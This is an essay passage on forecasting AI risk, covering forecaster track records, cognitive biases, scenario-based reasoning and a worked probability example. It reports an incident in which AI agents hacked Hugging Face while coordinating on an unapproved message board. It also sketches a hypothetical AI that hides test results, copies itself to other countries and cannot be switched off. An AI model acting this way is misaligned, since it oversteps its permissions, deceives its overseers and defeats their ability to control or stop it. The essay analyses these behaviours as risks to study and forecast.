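A childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000 illustrates the difference between learning about a risk from a description and learning about it from experience. Parents who read that figure may refuse the vaccine, while a doctor remembers thousands of vaccinations without trouble. Someone who has asked a chatbot a thousand questions without coming to harm is like the doctor. That experience is good evidence about asking chatbots questions, but poor evidence about a more capable system that can run programs and use the internet by itself.

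The students' gambles differ from AI in ways that limit the comparison. The gambles stayed the same from one click to the next, so more clicks would have given the students a better estimate. AI systems change every few months, so people may learn little about a new system from harmless experience with the previous one. People also can't experience human extinction before deciding whether to accept the risk of it.

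Transformative AI may not be a rare event. Hertwig and colleagues counted outcomes as rare if their probability was 20% or less, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. An event can be unprecedented and still likely, and experiments with rare prizes don't show whether people underestimate such events.

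Most people also learn about AI catastrophe from descriptions, which sometimes include a probability, such as a 5% chance of extinction. In the gambling experiment, people who read the odds acted as though rare events were more likely than they were. If readers treat that 5% the same way, they will give the risk too much weight.

Weber also reviewed research showing that people tend to fear a danger more if it seems catastrophic and beyond their control, or if it is new and hard to detect. Gradual warming seemed familiar and controllable to many people, who could imagine moving from Miami to Vancouver if Florida became too hot. An AI takeover has most of the characteristics that frighten people, so these findings imply that it would alarm them more than climate change does. Gradual disempowerment, which needs no sudden disaster, is more like climate change.

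### What happened to the tournament's forecasts

Forecasters' records provide a more direct test of whether people underestimate AI. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how participants did. They had given low probabilities to four AI results that then happened:

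| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. One such result would be weak evidence of a bad forecast. Four independent results would be much stronger evidence, but the same advances in language models probably contributed to all four.

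Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the results overlap so much that the experts deserve much less credit than that.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

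The correlations between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The superforecasters' underestimates of AI's test scores are therefore not enough reason to dismiss their low estimate of extinction risk. Someone could fail to foresee AI winning a gold medal in mathematics and still be right that people will keep control of it. The lack of a correlation doesn't show that the low estimate is right either. The short-term questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy as well as AI, so the overall scores could hide a relationship that holds only for the AI questions.

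### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel underestimated AI progress on a coding test. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

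The hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median expert had expected about two for 2026. Before GPT-5.2, the best four systems had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different problems, so AI systems as a whole had improved less than the individual scores suggested. Forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, and this result gives no reason to think they were too cautious.

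A forecast from spring 2026 may be another underestimate. The panel predicted the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that any AI system would reach on METR's tests by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's year-end forecast.

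The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. If each doubling took 4.5 months, the time that AI 2027's original model gave for its first doubling, that would take about six months. The trend could slow, but a forecaster who says 2030 needs a reason to expect it to slow sharply.

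Experts and superforecasters have since raised their expectations. The panel twice rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average rose by only 0.07. Superforecasters may have changed their ratings more because they learned from their earlier underestimates, or because impressive new systems were fresh in their minds.

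### Forecasts that were too high

The tournament's participants underestimated some developments but were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

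In Epoch AI's analysis of 421 forecasts for 2025, the median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The same forecasters were almost exactly right about the best AI score on a very hard mathematics test, predicting 40% when it was 40.7%. They underestimated the best score on a test of hacking skills, predicting 62% when it was 82%.

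Some forecasts of AI's overall progress have also been too early. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance of AI arriving by 2025, though he later disowned the figure. Events have moved more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, and in the months after publication its two main forecasters moved their median forecasts to later dates.

Forecasts that put human-level AI too early are easier to prove wrong than forecasts that put it too late. A forecast of human-level AI by 2025 had clearly failed by 2026, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2060 is too late unless human-level AI arrives before then. A list of failed AI predictions will therefore tend to contain more forecasts that were too early, even if forecasters make both mistakes equally often. Forecasts of AI test scores are a fairer check because errors in either direction can show up within a year or two.

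### Would more vivid examples have helped?

A person may underestimate AI's next test score because they have trouble imagining a system that good, but several ordinary habits can lead to the same mistake. One is anchoring, which means starting from a known number and adjusting it too little. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis predicted that three leading AI companies would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion.

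The old starting figure explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

People also tend to extend growth in a straight line. Suppose the longest task an AI system can do takes one hour in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. Someone who adds two hours each year expects ten hours after three more years, but if the length keeps doubling, it will be 32. She could make this mistake even after watching a vivid demonstration of the four-hour system.

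Caution would also lower forecasts, because people may avoid a high number for fear of looking gullible. Some forecasters thought the hacking test would be hard, without working out what the trend implied. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might bring more scrutiny. They misjudged the companies' incentives, and a more vivid picture of AI hacking might have made them more confident in that mistake.

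The people in Epoch AI's analysis underestimated the companies' revenue, even though they probably had dramatic ideas about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

The errors about climate technology also count against an explanation based on missing examples. Few people had seen a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air, so if unfamiliarity generally lowered forecasts, the climate forecasts should have been too low as well. Availability could still have contributed to the errors about AI, but we can't tell from the records how much.

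An experiment could test whether people underestimate AI because they lack vivid examples or because they extrapolate poorly. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to see a table of past scores, the same table with the growth rate worked out, or the same table with a striking demonstration of the latest system. A year later, they would compare the forecasts with the results. If seeing the growth rate removed most of the error, poor extrapolation would be the more likely cause. If seeing the demonstration did so without adding new information, a lack of vivid examples would be a better explanation.

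### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forecasters had previously had to imagine examples of this kind. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the hack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on a shared message board that nobody had approved. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior.

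The incident is memorable, and it is also good evidence that agents can cooperate in an attack on a real company without permission. How much a person should change her estimate depends on what she expected. Suppose she thought there was a 10% chance that people would eventually lose control of AI, and thinks an incident like this was twice as likely in that case as otherwise. Her estimate should rise to about 18%. To justify 40%, she would have to think the incident was six times as likely.

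The incident surprised Ajeya Cotra, an accomplished forecaster and one of the METR investigators. She had come third among the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack a major warning shot. Her surprise suggests that the attack taught well-informed people something new. But she had studied it closely, so it was probably more vivid to her than to almost anyone else.

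Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive changed little that summer. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, described its dates as only slightly earlier than before. Such a small change could be a sensible response to the incident, which is more relevant to whether people can control AI agents than to how soon AI will be able to do all human work.

Surveys from just before the incident provide a baseline for measuring its effect on estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimates, collected between 19 May and 10 June, were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that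 AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Jain's survey of American voters also predates the incident.

If the same people answered again, a general rise in their estimates wouldn't be enough to show an availability effect, because the incident justifies raising some estimates and other events happened at about the same time. On 12 June, for example, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. People who were responding to the evidence should raise their estimates for attacks by AI agents more than for, say, transport accidents. Weber's theory predicts that concern will rise sharply soon after the incident, then decline as the incident becomes less recent. Researchers could look for that decline by repeating the questions several times.

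Even people who are suitably worried may do too little. Weber described a "single action bias", in which people take one precaution against a danger and then stop because they feel less worried. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming changed how they farmed, changed their crop pricing or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. Similarly, an AI company whose agents escaped from a test environment could repair that environment and then feel less urgency about the other ways the agents might cause harm.

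## How can scenarios be used without being misled by them?

A reader can limit how much a scenario distorts her judgment by reducing it to its premises, describing the alternatives in equal detail, and making her probabilities add up to 100%. Researchers have tested several such remedies, but mostly on questions about politics, economics and general knowledge. The main trial on AI risk brought together people who disagreed, and it hardly changed their estimates. Detailed scenarios are also useful for finding gaps in a plan, even when they are improbable.

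### When is "that's only a vivid story" a good objection?

A critic who points out that vivid stories can inflate probability estimates hasn't shown that a particular story did so, or by how much. The experiments measure average effects across groups of people answering particular questions, and many of those effects are small or inconsistent. A vivid description doesn't make an event less likely, and a reader who raised her estimate for a bad reason may have started too low.

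Yudkowsky ended his chapter on bias by warning that any unwelcome true idea will seem to fit at least one known psychological error. Someone who doubts that AI will take over can accuse believers of the conjunction fallacy or the good-story bias. A believer can reply that doubters have no past extinction to remember and can't picture how a machine would gain power. Both accusations could be partly right, but neither helps predict what AI systems will do.

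Yudkowsky's example was a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A reviewer may call the book gloomy or naive, but finding out how often large asteroids hit the Earth requires studying astronomy and the historical record. He therefore told critics to find the factual errors first, and asked why the psychology should matter if there are none. This goes a little too far for long-range forecasts, which can be free of factual errors and still rest only on a feeling. It is then reasonable to ask where the feeling came from.

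Learning about biases can make people worse at weighing evidence. Yudkowsky described experiments from 2000 in which Taber and Lodge gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students worked harder to find fault with arguments they disliked, and their views moved further apart after they read an apparently balanced set of arguments. Students who knew more about politics were more prone to these errors because they had more objections ready. Knowing about biases also gives people more objections to use, so Yudkowsky urged readers to examine their own ideas as severely as other people's.

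An estimate is most open to the charge of vividness when the forecaster can't defend it without the story. She can test this by reducing the story to a short list of claims, without names, dates or scenes, and estimating the probability again. Suppose she gives an AI takeover a 30% chance after reading the story and 12% after reading the list. The evidence is the same, so the presentation must have affected at least one of her estimates. The lower one isn't necessarily better, because a list of steps can make an outcome look too unlikely. But if she says about 30% both times, a critic will have to dispute the claims themselves.

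She can also ask whether anyone has described the opposite outcome in as much detail. If she has read 50 pages about a takeover and one sentence about people keeping control, support theory predicts that she will give the second outcome too little weight. But if she reads 50 pages about each and concludes that the chances must be even, she is still judging probability by the amount of detail.

### Warnings and opposite outcomes

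Warning people about a bias does little to remove it. Yudkowsky cited an experiment based on a legal case about a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Among people given only the information available to the city beforehand, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to require precautions. Among people also told that the flood had happened, 57% thought it had been likely enough to make the city negligent. A third group was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them still called the city negligent. In other experiments, people usually denied that irrelevant information had influenced them when it had. A reader's impression that a story didn't affect her is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

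A specific question can reduce bias more than a general instruction to be fair. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People who were told to be fair still preferred the study they agreed with, and their opinions became more extreme. Another group was told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite, and they showed no clear sign of either problem. The experiment measured attitudes, not forecasts, but a reader could similarly ask whether she would accept a scenario's account of how a company behaves if the story ended well.

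Practice with feedback also helps. Yudkowsky reported an experiment in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. At first, 34% of the answers fell outside their ranges, when only 2% should have. After the researchers showed them their scores and explained the problem at length, the figure fell to 19%, so the training removed a little under half of the excess.

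### Training in base rates

The Good Judgment Project tested whether training improves real forecasts. This research team competed between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a Russian missile test by a given date. The team randomly assigned some of them to less than an hour of training on base rates, revising forecasts when new evidence arrives, averaging independent estimates, and common biases. After two years, Mellers and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the training had made forecasts more accurate.

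The project used Brier scores, which are based on the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08, while someone who gives it 60% scores 0.32. Trained forecasters' scores were 10% better than untrained forecasters' in the first year, and 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three.

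In the first year, another group received training in scenarios instead, and their scores improved by 11%. They learned to make probabilities add up correctly, question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and consider the best and worst cases. Tetlock's earlier scenario exercises, by contrast, made the better experts less accurate. The difference may be because his experts judged many specific futures separately, whereas these trainees learned the adding-up rule at the start. But they learned all the techniques together, so the result doesn't show how much that rule contributed.

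In the fourth year, trained forecasters could record which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparable past cases tended to be more accurate, although people may have used this method mainly where good comparisons existed. Transformative AI has few comparable cases, so base rates are more useful for narrower AI questions, such as how often a company releases a system by the date it announced.

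Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) dispute how much the training achieved. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, they reanalysed the data and argued that the evidence for greater forecasting ability looked different after they controlled for other variables. Mellers explains in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have looked more skilled than they were.

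The project compared people's scores on the same question, which partly corrects for people choosing easy questions but not for their choosing when to answer. In the first year, trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question, which accounted for some of their advantage. Updating often is useful, but it isn't the same as having better judgement on a given day. Mellers proposed settling the dispute through an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together.

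### Questions that resolve early

Forecasting tournaments work less well for existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes. One response is to ask forecasters how much a particular event in the next few years would change their long-term estimates. The answers have to satisfy a simple equation:

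current estimate = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it doesn't

If the appearance of a warning sign would raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe, its absence has to lower that estimate. Suppose she gives catastrophe a 10% chance and the sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. She could consistently say that she would move to 26% if it appeared and to 6% if it didn't, because 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 6 = 10. Moving to 26% if it appeared but staying at 10% if it didn't would be inconsistent, because it would imply a current estimate of 13.2%.

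A dramatic event can be useless for testing a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the data archive for a study of AI risk, includes the example of Eve, who gives AI catastrophe a 3% chance. She also sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Her estimate for AI catastrophe would still be 3% after such an attack, so whether one happens can't test that estimate.

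The study took place in April and May 2023, after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had failed to get experts and superforecasters to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible.

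In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics and the concerned group moved little towards each other. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. They were closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about how soon AI could do severe harm and what form the harm would take.

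The study was small, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how ordinary forecasters would respond. It also couldn't measure whether anyone became more accurate. But it's hard to blame the gap between the two sides on ignorance of each other's arguments. Scholars in other fields seem to change their minds more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of them could test their dispute with an experiment, which isn't possible for forecasts about 2100.

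### Using a scenario to test a plan

Scenarios can also be used to test an existing plan. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that people who recommend a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The AI 2027 team found a gap in its own recommendations this way, while writing a new scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman AI coder. The team realised that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and changed their real policy priorities too.

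A scenario can reveal that an agreement needs verification even if the story is improbable, because almost any agreement of this kind would need it. Writing out the events can also expose other weaknesses in a plan. A proposal to retrain workers may rely on a comparison with earlier machines, and fail if AI can also do the jobs people retrain for. A strategy of beating China to AGI may leave out what the winner would do next. A treaty may work only if governments ignore their incentives to break it.

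One reader objected that political leaders often act from ego or whim. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that the test is for checking the plan and doesn't require leaders to be rational. A plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally, as long as the planner gives a reason to expect it.

The choice of scenario can still decide which policies look good, and someone who tests every policy against an AI takeover will tend to favour policies designed for takeovers. The AI Futures Project imagines a company speeding up its research fiftyfold with a system it isn't sure it can trust, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes developers pay for harm does little here, because the company must either risk losing control or give up its lead. The team acknowledges that the law could matter much more if the main danger were criminal misuse.

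The AI Futures Project warns that writing a scenario can make writers more confident even though they are still confused about the parts they skipped, and that the simulation heuristic may lead them to overestimate the scenario's probability. It recommends policies that would also work in other plausible futures. For a modest policy, it suggests writing a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how contrived the story had to be to get there.

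Dated scenarios such as AI 2027 also contain predictions that others can check, whereas a statement that AI will soon transform research is too vague to test.

### Choosing several scenarios

Montgomery and Nelson warn in their Brookings report that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to fix on an initial estimate. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, produced several scenarios systematically. Its researchers began with 25 factors that could affect the future of AI and kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent. These included whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold and whether a broad group of countries would sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development.

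The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* bases its scenarios on nine factors, each with two possible values, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The researchers discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which alone removes 128 combinations. They sorted the rest into about ten storylines and consulted 20 experts, whose comments led them to add a long standoff to an arms-race scenario that had ended in open conflict. The final report presents five main scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

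Starting with combinations makes it harder to overlook a future because nobody has told a story about it. But researchers still use their judgement to choose which combinations to keep. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That makes sense for planning, but readers who treat the scenarios as a representative sample will overestimate misuse. The experts also included Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the scenarios aren't fully independent of AI 2027.

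The centre decided against giving its scenarios probabilities. For some sets of scenarios, probabilities that add up to 100% would be a mistake. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), GO-Science, the British government's science office, presents five scenarios for testing policies. It states that they are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each. A forecaster who wants to divide 100% among them first has to rewrite them so that only one can come true.

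### A worked example

In the earlier example, a woman's estimate of an AI takeover by 2050 rose from 10% to 25% after she read a story. She first defines a takeover as AI systems making the main decisions of the most powerful governments by the end of 2050, with people unable to take back control.

In the story, a company uses AI to do most of its research in 2031. An engineer discovers that the system has been hiding test results, but a rival is two months behind, so the managers keep the system running. It designs a successor, which copies itself to computers in four countries. By 2034 the successor runs two armies' supply networks, and when ministers order it switched off, they learn that nobody can do it.

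She removes the dates and scenes and estimates each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Her figures are only illustrations:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research at least threefold | 80% |
| Nobody has a reliable way to give such systems their developers' goals | 60% |
| A leading company uses one anyway | 70% |
| The system tries to take control | 40% |
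| It succeeds, and people can't reverse this | 40% |

The product of these is 5.4%. A sudden takeover could also happen in other ways, such as through the theft of a system, so she adds 3% and rounds the total to 8%.

Next, she writes four rival futures of about the same length, each starting with the same company in 2031:

- The managers move the system to sealed computers and send their findings to the rival, which discovers the same fault in its own AI. Both companies switch to slower systems that people can check. In 2034, ministers order a trial shutdown, and engineers complete it within an hour.
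- The system escapes and closes three ports for nine days. American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva and agree to limit AI training. In 2034, inspectors are counting chips in both countries, and a company that hid a data centre has lost its licence.
- The system's successor is barely better than the original. Chips are scarce, experiments take as long as ever, and investors leave. In 2034, the company sells half its data centres and survives on software for accountants.
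- The system works well, so banks, ministries and armies let it make more decisions. Officials who overrule it get worse results and lose their jobs. In 2045, ministers still sign its decisions, but none of them could govern without it.

She turns these into general outcomes and adds one for anything she has missed. If two seem to fit, she will count the one that did more to determine who was in control in 2050. She then judges each outcome separately, before revising her answers so that they add up to 100%:

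| Outcome by the end of 2050 | Separate estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes control suddenly | 20% | 8% |
| AI gains control gradually | 15% | 7% |
| People keep control of very capable AI | 45% | 35% |
| An agreement holds AI back | 25% | 15% |
| Progress stalls | 35% | 20% |
| Anything else | 10% | 15% |
| Total | 150% | 100% |

She gave takeover as a whole 25%, but her separate estimates for sudden and gradual takeover add up to 35%. Scaling all her estimates down proportionally would put takeover at 23% without correcting the reasoning behind it. Instead, she lists premises for the other outcomes, as she did for sudden takeover, and compares the results. She raises her estimate for "anything else" because people usually underestimate the probability of outcomes missing from a list.

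Her revised estimate for takeover is 15%, compared with 10% before the story and 25% after it. She learned from the story that a company may use its most capable system internally for months before selling it. Without that fact, she would have given the third premise 50% instead of 70%, and the product would have been 3.8%, so it justifies a rise of about 1.5 points. Most of the remaining increase to 15% comes from gradual takeover, which she had not considered when she said 10% and which wasn't in the story. She can find no support for the other ten points in her 25% estimate. This doesn't prove that the storytelling caused them, but she has no good reason to keep them.

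The 15% estimate is still rough. If all five premises were ten points more likely, the total probability of takeover would be about 23%, and if they were all ten points less likely, it would be about 12%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that a single probability can be the wrong tool when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. For example, if a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. CSET recommends reporting both the lower and upper figures, which it calls belief and plausibility respectively. The woman could likewise report her range and say which premises she knows least about.

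Finally, she chooses an early test. She gives a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will stay outside its developers' control for a month despite their efforts to stop it. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 27%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 12%, unless she has learned something else relevant. These numbers are consistent with her current estimate of 15%, because 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 12 = 15.
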